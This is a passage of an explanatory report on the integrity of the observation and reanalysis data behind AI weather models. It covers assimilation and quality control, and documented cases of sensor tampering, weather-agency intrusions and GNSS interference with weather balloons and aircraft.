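# Integrity of the Shared Weather and Climate Data Behind AI Forecasts

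## How observations become an AI forecast

An AI weather model is trained on past data to predict how the atmosphere will change, whereas a physics-based model solves equations for the motion and heating of the air. In 2025 and 2026, AI weather models moved from research into daily use at major forecasting centres. Nearly all of them rely on the same few data sources. They are trained mainly on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather made by the intergovernmental European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). They start each forecast from an estimate of the present weather, which is based on measurements from a worldwide network of instruments.

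Data integrity means that the data are complete and match what the instruments measured, except for recorded corrections. Provenance is the record of where the data came from and every change made since. Both matter more when many forecasts share one source, because a fault in that source reaches all of them, and comparing one AI forecast with another may not reveal it. The easiest way to see where a fault could enter is to follow a single reading, such as 18 °C from a thermometer two metres above the ground at a weather station.

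### From the instrument to the forecasting centre

The thermometer is part of the observing network of stations, balloons, buoys, ships, aircraft, radars and satellites whose readings weather services exchange worldwide. In *In situ and actively sensed observations plus observation quality control*, a lecture for ECMWF's training course, Healy (2024) describes the main sources and what each contributes.

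| Source | What it supplies | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Land stations | Pressure, temperature, dew point | Near the ground |
| Ships | Temperature, pressure, wind | About 25 m above the sea |
| Buoys | Pressure, wind | Sea surface |
| Radiosondes (instrument packages on weather balloons) | Temperature, humidity, wind | A profile up through the atmosphere |
| Aircraft | Temperature, wind, some humidity | Flight level, and profiles near airports |
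| Satellite sounders | Microwave and infrared radiation, which depends on temperature and humidity | Global |
| Scatterometers (satellite radars) | Echoes from the sea surface, which depend on the wind | Oceans |
| Radio occultation | The bending of signals from navigation satellites, which depends on temperature, humidity and pressure | Global |

Satellites supply most of the observations. ECMWF receives around 800 million observations a day and makes about 60 million available to its forecasting system after quality control, according to ECMWF's *From space to forecast* (2026). Some of the excluded data is good, because centres also thin out dense satellite data on purpose. Instruments in the air, on the ground and at sea supply only about a tenth of the data ECMWF uses, but Healy stresses that they have a large effect on forecasts. Satellites detect radiation, and ECMWF uses direct measurements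 from these other instruments to calibrate satellite instruments and find their biases. A fault in a few good thermometers or balloons can therefore matter more than their number suggests.

The station's national weather service passes on the 18 °C reading through a system coordinated by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a United Nations agency. Since 1971 this has been the Global Telecommunication System. Its replacement, WIS2, became operational on 1 January 2025 (WMO, *WIS2 Operational Newsletter*, 2025). Under WIS2, the weather service publishes the reading at its own node. A Global Broker notifies subscribers of the new data, a Global Cache holds a copy, and the forecasting centre downloads that copy. Elliott's *WIS 2.0 Update* (2026) reports four brokers and six caches.

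By 30 June 2026, 92 of WMO's 193 members had at least one working WIS2 node, according to WMO's *WIS2 Operational Newsletter (No.3)* (2026). WMO expects 90% of members to have moved to WIS2 by 2030 and plans to switch the old system off in 2033. Until then, gateways copy data from one system to the other, so a reading may reach a centre by either route. The brokers check each notice's format, place in the topic hierarchy and metadata, and reject any notice that doesn't comply. They don't check the readings, so a well-formed message with the wrong temperature would pass, and the receiving centre has to judge whether the number is plausible.

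### Weighing the reading against a forecast

When the reading reaches ECMWF, the centre already has a forecast temperature for that station and time. It comes from a short forecast, called the background, that the centre's physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), produced a few hours earlier. Data assimilation combines the background with new observations to produce the analysis, a gridded estimate of the state of the atmosphere from which the next forecast starts. The background is needed because surface readings are sparse over oceans, deserts and polar regions, and a forecast carries information into those regions from places where instruments took measurements.

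For one temperature at one place, assimilation is a weighted average:

analysis = background + K × (reading − background)

K = background error variance ÷ (background error variance + reading error variance)

Suppose the background gives 17 °C and the station reports 18 °C, each with a standard error of 1 °C. The variances are equal, so K is one half and the analysis is 17.5 °C. A thermometer with a standard error of 0.5 °C would raise K to 0.8 and the analysis to 17.8 °C. The analysis has a smaller standard error than either input, about 0.7 °C when their errors are equal, provided that the two errors are independent and the centre has judged their size correctly. The second condition matters for integrity because the centre weights a thermometer by how well such thermometers usually perform.

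A real system solves the same problem for millions of quantities at once. ECMWF's version, four-dimensional variational assimilation (4D-Var), searches for the evolution of the atmosphere over several hours that best fits both the background and all the observations from those hours. Each correction also spreads to neighbouring places and related variables. For a satellite, the system computes the radiation the instrument should detect if the background is right, then compares it with the radiation actually detected. Healy calls the difference between an observation and the background the departure. For temperatures from radiosondes and aircraft in the middle of the troposphere, the layer where most weather happens, departures typically have a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.0 °C.

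The worked example slightly simplifies the history. ECMWF's atmospheric 4D-Var began using station temperatures at two metres only with IFS Cycle 49r1, which entered service in November 2024, according to AlphaGalileo's *Forecast upgrade improves wind and temperature predictions*. ERA5 uses an older version of the system, so the same kind of reading can affect today's analysis and the ERA5 archive differently.

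If the station reports 22 °C, the departure from the background is 5 °C. Since both the background and the reading have errors of about 1 °C, differences between them should have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 °C. The departure is about 3.5 times that, so a check that rejects anything beyond three standard deviations rejects the reading. If the reading had been kept at full weight, the analysis would have been 19.5 °C.

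Such checks are the core of quality control, the screening that rejects or down-weights implausible observations. At ECMWF, a "first guess check" removes very bad data, and later steps reduce the influence of doubtful readings without discarding them. One of these later steps, variational quality control, assumes that the departures of ordinary readings follow a bell curve, while those of gross errors are equally likely to fall anywhere in a wide range. The system uses Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability that a departure comes from a gross error, then multiplies the departure by one minus that probability.

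Suppose, using invented numbers, that one reading in a hundred is a gross error and that gross errors fall evenly within 10 °C either side of the background. In the station example, a reading 1 °C from the background has a 0.2% chance of being a gross error and keeps almost all its weight. The chance rises to about 48% at 5 °C and about 94% at 6 °C. ECMWF also uses a second scheme, the Huber norm, which gives large departures more weight. Healy asks whether ECMWF should return to the stricter method and says this is under debate.

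A large departure can also mean that the forecast is wrong and the instrument is right. Healy gives the real example of Tropical Cyclone Mocha, where large departures caused problems at ECMWF on 13 May 2023. In violent weather, the background is likely to be far off, and losing an accurate reading would do the most harm. A strict check rejects good data on such days, but loosening it lets in more bad data on all other days.

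The limit can also miss small, persistent faults. A thermometer that drifts until it reads 1 °C too warm stays well inside the limit, but in the example it raises the analysis by half a degree every time. Centres therefore monitor averages as well as single readings. *Using Data Assimilation Tools to Dissect GraphDOP* (Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues, 2025) notes that many centres monitor the differences between observations and forecasts to find instrument faults or weaknesses in the model. A persistent difference shows that something is wrong, but other evidence, such as readings from neighbouring stations or a different kind of instrument, is needed to tell whether the fault is in the thermometer or the model.

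### The current analysis and the ERA5 archive

The 18 °C observation has now influenced the current analysis. It is also archived and can be used again years later in a reanalysis, which is a consistent reconstruction of past weather made by running one assimilation system over decades of observations. Old operational analyses are a poor substitute because centres keep improving their systems, so a jump in the series could come from new software as easily as from the weather.

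ERA5 is ECMWF's fifth-generation atmospheric reanalysis, produced within the European Union's Copernicus Climate Change Service. Its grid points lie about 30 km apart. Meteorological Technology International's *Machine learning opens new possibilities for global atmospheric reanalysis* describes ERA5 as the basis for training most leading AI weather models. Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri (2025) write in *MAUSAM* that practically all such models are trained on it, wholly or in part.

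ERA5 combines more than ten million observations a day with a physics-based model that fills the space between them. Gupta and colleagues note that ERA5 can therefore contain the model's biases and errors from the assimilation. The archive stays close to the measurements where instruments were plentiful, but is mostly model output where they were few. It also has known faults, including a warm bias in the lower stratosphere from 2000 to 2006. Its successor, ERA6, uses a newer version of the IFS, Cycle 49r2 (Chevallier, Clare and Lang, 2026, *IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2*).

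### Training a model and starting a forecast

ECMWF's AI weather model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), shows how a model uses both products. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure for the single-forecast version. During training, the model receives the state of the atmosphere from ERA5 at two past times six hours apart, and estimates the state six hours after the second. The training program compares this estimate with ERA5 for the same time, computes a weighted average of the squared errors, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce that average. It did this 260,000 times, on data from 1979 to 2022.

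A shorter tuning stage followed, with about 7,900 steps on ECMWF's operational analyses from 2016 to 2022. In this stage the model was trained on its own output, forecasting six hours ahead, then another six from that result, and so on up to three days. Tuning on operational analyses prepares the model for the data it will use in operation, which differ from ERA5. The technical paper *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), on an ECMWF model for longer ranges, warns that a model trained on either ERA5 or the operational analyses can face a shift in its input data when it starts from the other.

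To make a real forecast, AIFS takes the two latest analyses, computes the weather six hours ahead, and feeds the result back in to compute the next step. A ten-day forecast takes 40 steps and about two and a half minutes on a single graphics processor. Observations such as the station's 18 °C reach the forecast only through the analysis, so ECMWF still has to run its physics-based system and its assimilation before AIFS can start.

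What a model learns from a flawed training archive stays in it until somebody retrains it, and affects forecasts even when they start from good analyses. A flawed analysis damages the forecasts that start from it. It can also affect the next analyses, because the physics-based model carries the error into the next background, but new observations gradually reduce it.

An AI model can depend so closely on the particular analyses it starts from that even a planned improvement to them makes its forecasts worse until it is retrained. On 12 May 2026 ECMWF moved the IFS to Cycle 50r1, which has a new sea-ice model and links ocean and atmosphere more closely. In tests before the change, the existing AIFS did worse when it started from the new analyses. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the work to fix this with five months of prototype data. An extra round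 of tuning on the prototype data alone either overfitted or failed to capture the new behaviour. Mixing the prototype data with older analyses in the last stage of training worked better, and ECMWF brought the retrained version into service on the same day as the new IFS.

### Systems in operational use

AIFS has been operational since 25 February 2025. Version 1.1 followed on 27 August 2025 to correct a problem with rainfall. A companion system, AIFS ENS, produces an ensemble, a set of slightly different forecasts that show the range of possible outcomes. It entered service with 51 forecasts on 1 July 2025, as ECMWF (2025) announced. Version 2 of both systems was introduced on 12 May 2026. According to the implementation notes from ECMWF (2026), version 2 of AIFS ENS was trained on ERA5 for 1979 to 2022 and on operational and prototype analyses for 2018 to 2024, and it starts from the current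 IFS analysis. On the same day, ECMWF ended its experimental runs of four AI models from outside developers, Aurora, FourCastNet, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. On 4 December 2026, ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) presented experimental AI forecasts for up to six weeks ahead.

In the United States, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) runs three forecasting systems that use AI. The Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) makes a single forecast. AIGEFS, the ensemble version, has 31 members and needs only 9% of the computing power of NOAA's physics-based ensemble, according to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026). HGEFS combines the AI and physics-based ensembles, for a total of 62 forecasts, and did better than either alone in early tests. Version 1.1 of AIGFS took effect on 27 July 2026. NOAA tuned it on four years of analyses from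 its own Global Data Assimilation System, according to the National Weather Service's *Implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) upgrade (v1.1)* (2026). NOAA and ECMWF therefore run separate assimilation systems, which gives some protection against a mistake at one centre. The protection is weaker against a fault in the observations, because both centres draw on the same international exchange.

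### Forecasting straight from observations

A direct-observation model learns from past observations to predict later ones, and it forecasts from the raw readings without first producing an analysis in a separate assimilation step. ECMWF's research model GraphDOP takes in twelve hours of satellite and conventional observations, combines them into an internal representation of the atmosphere, and predicts what instruments will measure over the following hours. The motive, according to Boucher, Alexe and colleagues (2026) in *AI-DOP*, is that models trained only on a reanalysis inherit the limits of the assimilation system behind it, which leaves some of the information in the observations unused. In their scores for June 2022, GraphDOP matched the IFS in the upper air at twelve hours but did worse at longer ranges. By November 2026 ECMWF had a real-time prototype, which processes the latest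 30 hours of observations in six-hour windows. The design helps data integrity by removing the dependence on ERA5 and the current analysis, but hurts it by removing the background against which 4D-Var tests each reading. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) lists real-time quality control and changes in the observing network among the problems still to solve.

### Where bad data can enter

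One way observations enter the models now in operation is through the training archive, which comprises ERA5 and the more recent analyses that centres use for tuning. Many developers train on ERA5, so an error in it can recur in models from otherwise unrelated organisations. But ERA5 is also well suited to audits because it has a long record and is produced by a single method.

Current observations arrive within hours of measurement, which leaves little time to investigate a strange value, so automatic quality control does most of the checking. A wrong temperature at one station usually has a small, local effect because it is weighed against the background forecast, neighbouring stations and satellite data. This protection is weaker in remote regions and when a fault affects many instruments of one type at once.

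The data used to score forecasts get less attention. They affect which model looks best and whether anyone notices that a model is wrong, but not the forecast itself. Gupta and colleagues scored seven AI systems over India in 2022 against ERA5, ECMWF's operational products and 458 ground stations. Errors against the stations were 15 to 45% larger than errors against ERA5. Six of the seven systems did best against ERA5, on which they had trained. The exception, Aurora, had trained on a mix of sixteen datasets.

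Faults in ERA5 may not explain the whole gap. A station measures one spot, while a grid value represents an area about 30 km across, so the two would differ even if both were perfect. Gupta and colleagues also suspect that the Indian rain gauges miss some rain. Still, scoring a model against ERA5 is circular if the model was trained on ERA5, because any bias it learned from the data counts as accuracy.

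After the May 2026 upgrade of AIFS to version 2, temperature errors over the Arctic appeared to rise by 30% when Chantry and colleagues scored each version against the analysis it had started from. Those analyses differed between the two versions, and the increase was less evident when the forecasts were scored against observations. NOAA scores its AI models against both observations and gridded analyses (National Weather Service, *Addition of AIGFS/AIGEFS/HGEFS model verification*, 2026), which makes such a problem easier to spot.

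### How integrity fails

Assimilation uses the same arithmetic whether a fault in the data is accidental or deliberate, so the form of the fault affects the forecast more than the intent behind it.

A reading can be false because the number was changed after the measurement, or because the instrument accurately measured the wrong thing, like a thermometer next to a warm exhaust. Quality control is good at catching extreme, isolated false readings but much worse at catching small, persistent ones.

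The harm from missing readings is harder to notice. If the station in the example sends no reading, the analysis stays at the background's 17 °C and its standard error goes back up from 0.7 to 1 °C. The forecast still comes out on time and looks normal. The average error later turns out to be slightly larger, but this is hard to trace to one station's missing data.

A weather service may move a station, fit a new sensor or alter its processing software without documenting the change. The data series then shifts for reasons unrelated to the weather, but each individual number remains plausible. ECMWF documented its May 2026 change and gave advance notice, which allowed its staff to retrain AIFS. ECMWF also publishes AIFS for others to run, and anyone who missed the notice and kept running the old version on the new analyses would have got worse forecasts without an error message.

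Once an original reading or a station's history is lost, nobody can test a suspicious value or correct it in the next reanalysis. Radiosonde reports are a mild example of this loss. Reports in the old format contain fewer than 100 levels and give only the launch location, although the wind can carry a balloon far from there. Healy shows one that drifted about 320 km. The newer format holds up to 8,000 levels, with a time and position for each. When ECMWF began to account for drift in June 2018, forecasts matched balloon readings better above roughly 12 km. If an ascent survives only as an old-format report, its measured path is missing, and a reanalysis can at best estimate it.

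## Documented cases of tampering with instruments and intrusion into weather agencies

In documented cases, people have interfered with weather instruments and changed readings on their way to users. Breaking into the agency that holds the data is another way to falsify it. Intruders have broken into at least two national weather agencies, though neither agency has reported altered observations. The latest suspected case of interference, in April 2026, involved a thermometer at Paris Charles de Gaulle Airport whose readings decided bets on the day's highest temperature.

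### The thermometer at Charles de Gaulle

Météo-France, the French weather service, runs an automatic station at the airport, mainly for flight safety. Polymarket, an online prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, offered daily contracts on the highest temperature in Paris. Until 19 April, it settled them using only this station's readings.

The recorded temperature jumped by 4 °C on the evening of 6 April and by 5 °C on the evening of 15 April, according to station data in Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). Each jump set the maximum for the day. On 15 April the temperature reached 18.8 °C in the late afternoon, fell to 16.9 °C, then rose to 21.9 °C within 12 minutes. Humidity dropped abruptly at about the same time. The drop is limited evidence of tampering, because any heat source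 that warms air by 5 °C without changing its water content lowers its relative humidity by about a quarter.

Readings from nearby stations are stronger evidence of tampering. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) cites an analysis by the French firm Bubblemaps, which found that no other station in the area recorded the 15 April spike. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose company certifies weather data for insurers, made the same point about the airport readings in DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather*, and noted that the anomaly coincided closely with the period that decided the bets.

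The largest reported win came on 15 April, when an anonymous trader staked $119 and made a profit of $21,398. Those figures imply a price of about half a cent per dollar of payout, equivalent to a chance of winning of roughly 1 in 180. Insurance Journal, using Polymarket's data, describes a bet that 18 °C would not be the day's maximum, while other reports describe a bet on 22 °C. The stake was about 20 times the trader's usual wager, according to Bubblemaps, and the trader later deleted the account. Another user turned $500 into more than $3,000 by betting on 22 °C.

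DL News describes a recently created account that won nearly $14,000 from a $735 bet that the maximum temperature on 6 April would be 21 °C, and a further $2,200 by betting against 18 °C. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim) also reports a $14,000 win but gives the winning temperature as 22 °C. The contracts for the two days attracted about $1.4 million in bets, and each day's total was more than double the usual April volume. Some of that money may have come from traders reacting to the strange readings, so the volume alone is weak evidence that anyone knew about them in advance.

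According to public reports, people outside Météo-France raised the alarm. Members of Infoclimat, a French association of weather and climate enthusiasts, flagged both spikes to the agency. Traders and independent meteorologists questioned the results on a weather forum, and Hallali, a former Météo-France employee, also reported the anomaly. Hallali was watching the station closely because of insurance policies that pay out when a measured value crosses a threshold, without requiring proof of loss. Many of the people who checked the readings therefore had an interest in that thermometer, and most stations don't have observers with that kind of interest.

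Météo-France's technicians examined the sensor data and inspected the station. The agency then filed a complaint with the airport gendarmerie for tampering with an automated data processing system, citing its data analysis and "physical findings" on one instrument. On 19 April Polymarket switched its Paris contracts to the station at Le Bourget, another airport near the city. The switch removed the incentive to interfere at Charles de Gaulle, but the bets still depended on a single station.

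### What is established and what is suspected

The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May and assigned it to OFAC, the French police's cybercrime office, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026) by ANJ, France's gambling regulator. On 16 July, ANJ ordered internet providers to block Polymarket, mainly because it regards the site as advertising for illegal gambling. ANJ was also concerned that people could manipulate some wagers, according to Kar-Gupta's *France blocks access to Polymarket website* (2026).

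In August, Polymarket announced a legal challenge to the block. 24matins' *Polymarket attaque son blocage en France et relance le bras de fer* (2026), published on 23 August, still described the sensor manipulation as alleged. No arrest or charge appears to have become public by then.

The spikes, the payouts, the complaint and the investigation are established. There is strong suspicion, but not proof, that somebody caused the spikes deliberately. A natural explanation would have to account for two sharp evening jumps, nine days apart, at the one station that decided the bets, as well as for the physical findings. There is less evidence against any particular bettor. Some traders routinely bet on very unlikely outcomes because those bets are cheap, and a few of them will win when something odd happens, whoever caused it. The unusually large stake and the deleted account justify an investigation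 but don't show that the winner touched the instrument or knew who did.

No authority has publicly confirmed a method. ANJ writes that weather sensors "may have been hacked", which could suggest a computer intrusion, but Météo-France's reference to physical findings points to tampering with the instrument itself. The alleged offence, disrupting a data system, can cover both. Investigators also have to connect a trading account to a person, and ANJ says the Polymarket service open to French and European users had no system for verifying identity.

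Hallali warned that a false reading could endanger aircraft, since airports use these data for take-offs, landings and choosing runways. The Polymarket contracts lacked the protection that data assimilation gives a forecast, so a false value only had to remain in the station's record long enough to settle the bet.

### Weather betting as a motive

Bettors tried to corrupt official temperatures a century before Polymarket. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The real-world consequences of gambling on the weather* (2026), the historian Jamie Pietruska describes gambling syndicates that ran lotteries on daily temperatures in large American cities in the 1910s and 1920s. The syndicates picked winners using the government temperatures printed in newspapers. The Albany syndicate reportedly sold 20,000 tickets a day and made $2,300.

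In the 1920s, gamblers in St. Louis and other cities offered Weather Bureau officials up to $1,000 to falsify the hourly temperature record. In St. Louis, gamblers also altered reports while messenger boys were carrying them to newspaper offices. The Bureau responded by asking newspapers to refuse any report with erasures, an early check on whether data had changed in transit. This check could not detect a false number that a bribed official had written without erasures.

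Some people in New Orleans wanted newspapers to stop printing weather data for a month to curb the gambling. In 1929 the head of the Weather Bureau objected that the bureau could not withhold such important information from the public. Open data still present the same difficulty, because the readings that forecasters and pilots need can just as easily be used to settle bets. Police at the time also struggled to stop the lotteries, and in 1950 the St. Louis weather racket was reportedly still taking in $2.6 million a year.

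The sums are now much larger. *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co. on Markets* (Gil, 2026) reported in August that trading in climate and weather contracts on Kalshi, an American prediction market, had grown by 500% in a year and was on course for $1.1 billion a year. The growth figures come from Kalshi's own announcement. Most of this money is unrelated to cheating, but a larger market can mean a larger payout for anyone able to influence a reading. ANJ's *Prediction market platforms* describes the general problem as a financial incentive for people to bring about an event they have bet on.

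On 27 August 2026 Kalshi and The Weather Company, which runs The Weather Channel app, announced an agreement to use The Weather Company's data to settle some of Kalshi's weather contracts. On 14 August The Weather Company had already replaced the US National Weather Service as the source for New York's daily maximum temperature. The change would make tampering harder if the company calculates its figure from several independent stations, because interfering with one of them would be unlikely to shift the result much, but a figure taken from a single public station would be as exposed as before.

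The agreement also gives The Weather Company, whose record decides the bets, a commercial interest in the betting. The company displays Kalshi's odds in its app and on its website, and it may earn a fee when readers open an account through its links. It discloses the arrangement. Nothing suggests that the company has altered any data, but an outsider would need the underlying measurements and the method to check a disputed result.

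### Rain gauges and crop insurance

Two ranchers from south-eastern Colorado tampered with government rain gauges to collect money from a federal crop-insurance programme. According to the US Attorney's Office for Colorado, the scheme ran from July 2016 to June 2017 and involved gauges in Colorado and western Kansas. The policies paid out when the rainfall index for an area fell below an insured level, so a gauge that recorded too little rain could trigger a payment even if the policyholder had lost nothing.

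The ranchers pleaded guilty, and a federal court sentenced one of them to six months in prison and the other to two months. They agreed to pay about $3.1 million in restitution and a further $3.5 million to settle civil claims. Investigators had the damaged gauges as physical evidence. Unlike the Paris spikes, the false values looked like dry weather, which is common in that part of the country. A single low total at a dry site is less suspicious than a 5 °C jump in 12 minutes.

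The rainfall index came from a gridded NOAA product, which estimates rainfall between gauges from readings at nearby gauges. A false reading at one gauge could therefore lower the estimate for land some distance away. Where gauges are far apart, each one affects the estimates for a larger area, and there are fewer nearby readings to check it against.

### Air-quality monitors in China

The officials in the Chinese cases had a different motive, which was to make their own results look better. The central government judges cities partly by their air quality, and local officials had access to some of the instruments that measured it. In February and March 2016, officials in the city of Xi'an interfered with the sampling equipment at an automatic monitoring station so that it recorded cleaner air. The national monitoring centre noticed abnormal data and inspected the station. In 2017 a court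 in Xi'an convicted the officials and sentenced them to up to 22 months in prison.

China's Supreme People's Court later adopted the judgment as a guiding case for lower courts. Under the judgment, physical interference with an environmental monitor counts as damage to a computer information system if it seriously distorts the data. Météo-France's complaint relies on a similar idea, that corrupting a data system is a legal wrong even if nobody has broken into a computer.

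A larger scheme took place in Linfen, a coal city in Shanxi province. According to China's environment ministry, people working for the local government interfered with six national monitoring stations more than 100 times between April 2017 and March 2018, and seriously distorted the data on 53 occasions. The central government had already taken control of such stations, partly to keep local officials away from the results, but this did not prevent the tampering. In 2018 a court convicted 16 people, including the former head of the city's environmental bureau.

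*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He, Jia and Liu, 2022) compared reported pollution in many Chinese cities just before and just after they switched to automatic monitoring. Reported concentrations of PM10, particles up to ten micrometres across, rose by 35% at the switch and stayed higher. Actual pollution is very unlikely to have jumped on the day the equipment changed in so many cities, so the earlier figures must have been too low. The comparison can't separate deliberate falsification from poor measurement, but it suggests a far larger problem than the court cases do.

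Automation made it harder to alter numbers by hand between the instrument and the public report. In Xi'an and Linfen, officials interfered with the automatic instruments instead. A secure channel from the station to the forecasting centre would not prevent such interference, because it would deliver whatever the sensor recorded. Interference with satellite navigation can falsify a weather balloon's reported position without anyone touching the balloon.

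### Intrusions into weather agencies

NOAA confirmed in November 2014 that attackers had compromised four of its websites in the preceding weeks. It carried out unscheduled maintenance in response, and some satellite data stopped reaching forecasting centres for about two days. NOAA said it had restored all services and that the incident had not prevented it from issuing forecasts. Congressman Frank Wolf said NOAA had privately blamed China, but the agency did not publicly name a culprit.

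The only known effect on weather data was a gap, apparently caused by the effort to contain the attack. No public account describes false observations entering the system. But an agency that disconnects its own computers to stop an intruder can cut off data to forecasters in other countries.

Australia's Bureau of Meteorology discovered an intrusion in 2015, and the press reported it that December. The Bureau said that month that its systems were fully operational and that it was still providing reliable weather information. Prime Minister Malcolm Turnbull confirmed the intrusion in April 2016. In its 2016 threat report, the Australian Cyber Security Centre attributed the main compromise to a foreign intelligence service and said the intruder had searched for and copied an unknown quantity of documents.

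Espionage is the most likely motive in the Australian case. A spy seeking documents usually has good reason not to alter weather data, since a visible fault would prompt an investigation. But the access needed to steal files from a weather agency may sometimes also allow an intruder to change observations or forecasts. It is not publicly known how close the intruder came to the systems that handle them. An agency can rule out alteration only if it can compare its records with copies that the intruder couldn't reach.

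### Comparing the cases

| Case | Motive | Known scale | Detection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US temperature reports, 1920s | Betting | St. Louis and other cities; bribes of up to $1,000 | Erasures were a warning sign | Bureau asked newspapers to refuse altered reports |
| NOAA, 2014 | Not publicly established | Four websites; about two days without some satellite data | NOAA staff | Services restored |
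| Australian Bureau of Meteorology, 2015 | Probably espionage | Unknown quantity of documents | Government security investigation | Attribution to an unnamed foreign intelligence service |
| Xi'an air monitor, 2016 | Better official results | One station in the court's account | Abnormal data, then an inspection | Prison terms of up to 22 months |
| Colorado and Kansas rain gauges, 2016–17 | Insurance payments | Gauges in two states | Damaged gauges | Two prison terms; about $6.6 million in payments |
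| Linfen air monitors, 2017–18 | Better official results | Six stations, more than 100 times | Ministry investigation | 16 convictions |
| Paris airport, April 2026 | Suspected betting fraud | One station, two evenings | Enthusiasts, traders and meteorologists | Investigation; no publicly known charge |

In every proven or suspected case of interference with readings, someone stood to gain from a particular number. None of the known perpetrators or suspects seems to have cared about the weather forecast. The cases in Colorado, Kansas and China show that people with ordinary means can tamper with official instruments. Deliberately degrading a global forecast would be much harder, and the documented cases offer little evidence on whether anyone could do it by tampering with stations.

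Detection depended on independent evidence, such as a neighbouring station's readings, a damaged instrument or an erasure on a sheet of paper. In Paris it also depended on people who cared about one thermometer, and the first report there didn't prevent a second spike nine days later. A remote station with no neighbours and no money depending on its readings has few such observers, although forecasting centres check its readings against their background forecasts.

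These cases cannot show how often tampering goes unnoticed. Cases become public when the false values are conspicuous, the damage is visible or an investigator already has a reason to look. Someone who changed a temperature reading by half a degree and then stopped might leave no trace. The Chinese comparison avoids this problem by testing for a sudden change across many cities, but it relied on a change of equipment on known dates, and weather services rarely have a comparable event to use.

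No publicly documented case is known to have changed an AI forecast. The timing of the Paris case makes it the closest candidate, because AI models were already in daily use and ECMWF had begun to assimilate station temperatures in 2024. But quality control would probably have rejected or down-weighted the 5 °C spike. The 4 °C spike on 6 April would have been slightly harder to catch. To measure the effect, a centre could repeat its assimilation with and without each reading and start an AI forecast from both analyses. No centre appears to have published such a test.

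The older cases could affect AI forecasts only through the training archive. China's particle monitors did not supply observations to ERA5. The American rain gauges could more plausibly have had an effect, because ERA5 uses rainfall estimates for the United States that combine radar and gauge data, and AIFS was trained on the years in question. Whether the damaged gauges contributed to those estimates is unknown, and investigators in the criminal case had no reason to check. The NOAA interruption also falls within the training period, but it lasted only two days out of 44 years, and other satellites and instruments were still supplying data.

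## Radio interference with satellites, balloons and aircraft

A distant radio transmitter can spoil a weather observation even when the instrument works perfectly. Weather balloons, aircraft and radio-occultation satellites rely on signals from global navigation satellite systems (GNSS) such as GPS and Galileo, which travel more than 20,000 km and arrive weaker than thermal noise. Passive microwave satellites detect the faint radiation that air, sea and land emit naturally, and any transmitter on the same frequencies adds to the signal they measure.

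Kriezis, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers* that jamming stops a GNSS receiver from working out its position, while spoofing leads it to a wrong one. Jamming therefore tends to cause missing weather readings, and spoofing false ones. Ordinary transmitters can cause both problems in microwave satellite data. According to Onrubia, Oliva and colleagues (2026) in *Assessment of the RFI environment in key passive microwave bands*, medium-strength interference causes gaps in the data, while weak interference mostly goes undetected and distorts the measurements.

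### Balloons that seemed to be over Beirut

A radiosonde usually has no wind sensor. The ground station calculates the wind from the balloon's drift, so a balloon that drifts 1,200 m in a minute indicates a wind of 20 m/s. If jamming stops the radiosonde from getting its position, the temperature and humidity still arrive by radio but the wind is missing. Some radiosondes also derive pressure from their GNSS height, so they lose that too.

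Spoofing can make a balloon appear to jump to another place and stay there. A jump of 200 km between readings one second apart would imply a wind of 200 km per second, which any quality control would reject. After the jump, the balloon seems to hover, which implies almost no wind, an absurd result in the jet stream but one that could be plausible near the ground. The temperature readings may be correct but assigned to the wrong location.

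*The Impact of GPS Interference in the Middle East* (Ieropoulos, 2024) reports such false positions over the eastern Mediterranean. The study used two inexpensive radio receivers for a year and concentrated on the months after 20 October 2023. One receiver picked up signals from weather balloons and passed their positions to SondeHub, a public tracking site. The other picked up signals from aircraft. On a map covering October 2023 to June 2024, most balloons came down over the Mediterranean in the usual pattern, but a separate cluster seemed to come from Beirut. The first case was on 18 November 2023.

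A cluster of reported positions in one place points to spoofing, since a jammed receiver would normally report no position. It doesn't suggest that anyone was targeting balloons. Kriezis and colleagues note that most spoofing observed in the real world covers a wide area and has no particular target. Ieropoulos reports that Israel's military confirmed blocking GPS to disrupt missiles and drones.

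Ieropoulos concludes that the interference distorts forecasting models, but the study doesn't test this. It doesn't report how many balloons were affected or compare any forecasts. Weather services also don't exchange their soundings through SondeHub. The weather service that launched a balloon would probably have received the same false positions, but it could have removed them before sending the report.

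The Finnish Meteorological Institute launches two weather balloons a day from Sodankylä in northern Finland, inside the Arctic Circle. It has lost their positions "a few times" and suspects Russian jamming, according to The Barents Observer's *Finland suspects Russia jams GPS signals vital for weather balloons*. A few failures would be a small share of about 730 launches a year, but each failure matters more in the Arctic than it would in central Europe because there are fewer other balloons nearby.

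### Aircraft over the Baltic

The numbers for aircraft are much larger. Between January and April 2025, jamming and spoofing affected about 123,000 aircraft over the Baltic region, and 27.4% of flights there in April. These figures come from a report that governments in the region sent to the International Civil Aviation Organization, as described by Travel Tomorrow. The governments traced the interference to Kaliningrad, St Petersburg, Smolensk and Rostov. Disturbances had been concentrated in the Gulf of Finland, but in 2026 the Finnish broadcaster Yle reported them farther west, according to Daily Sabah's *Russian GPS jamming, NATO attack fears raise alarm in Baltic region*.

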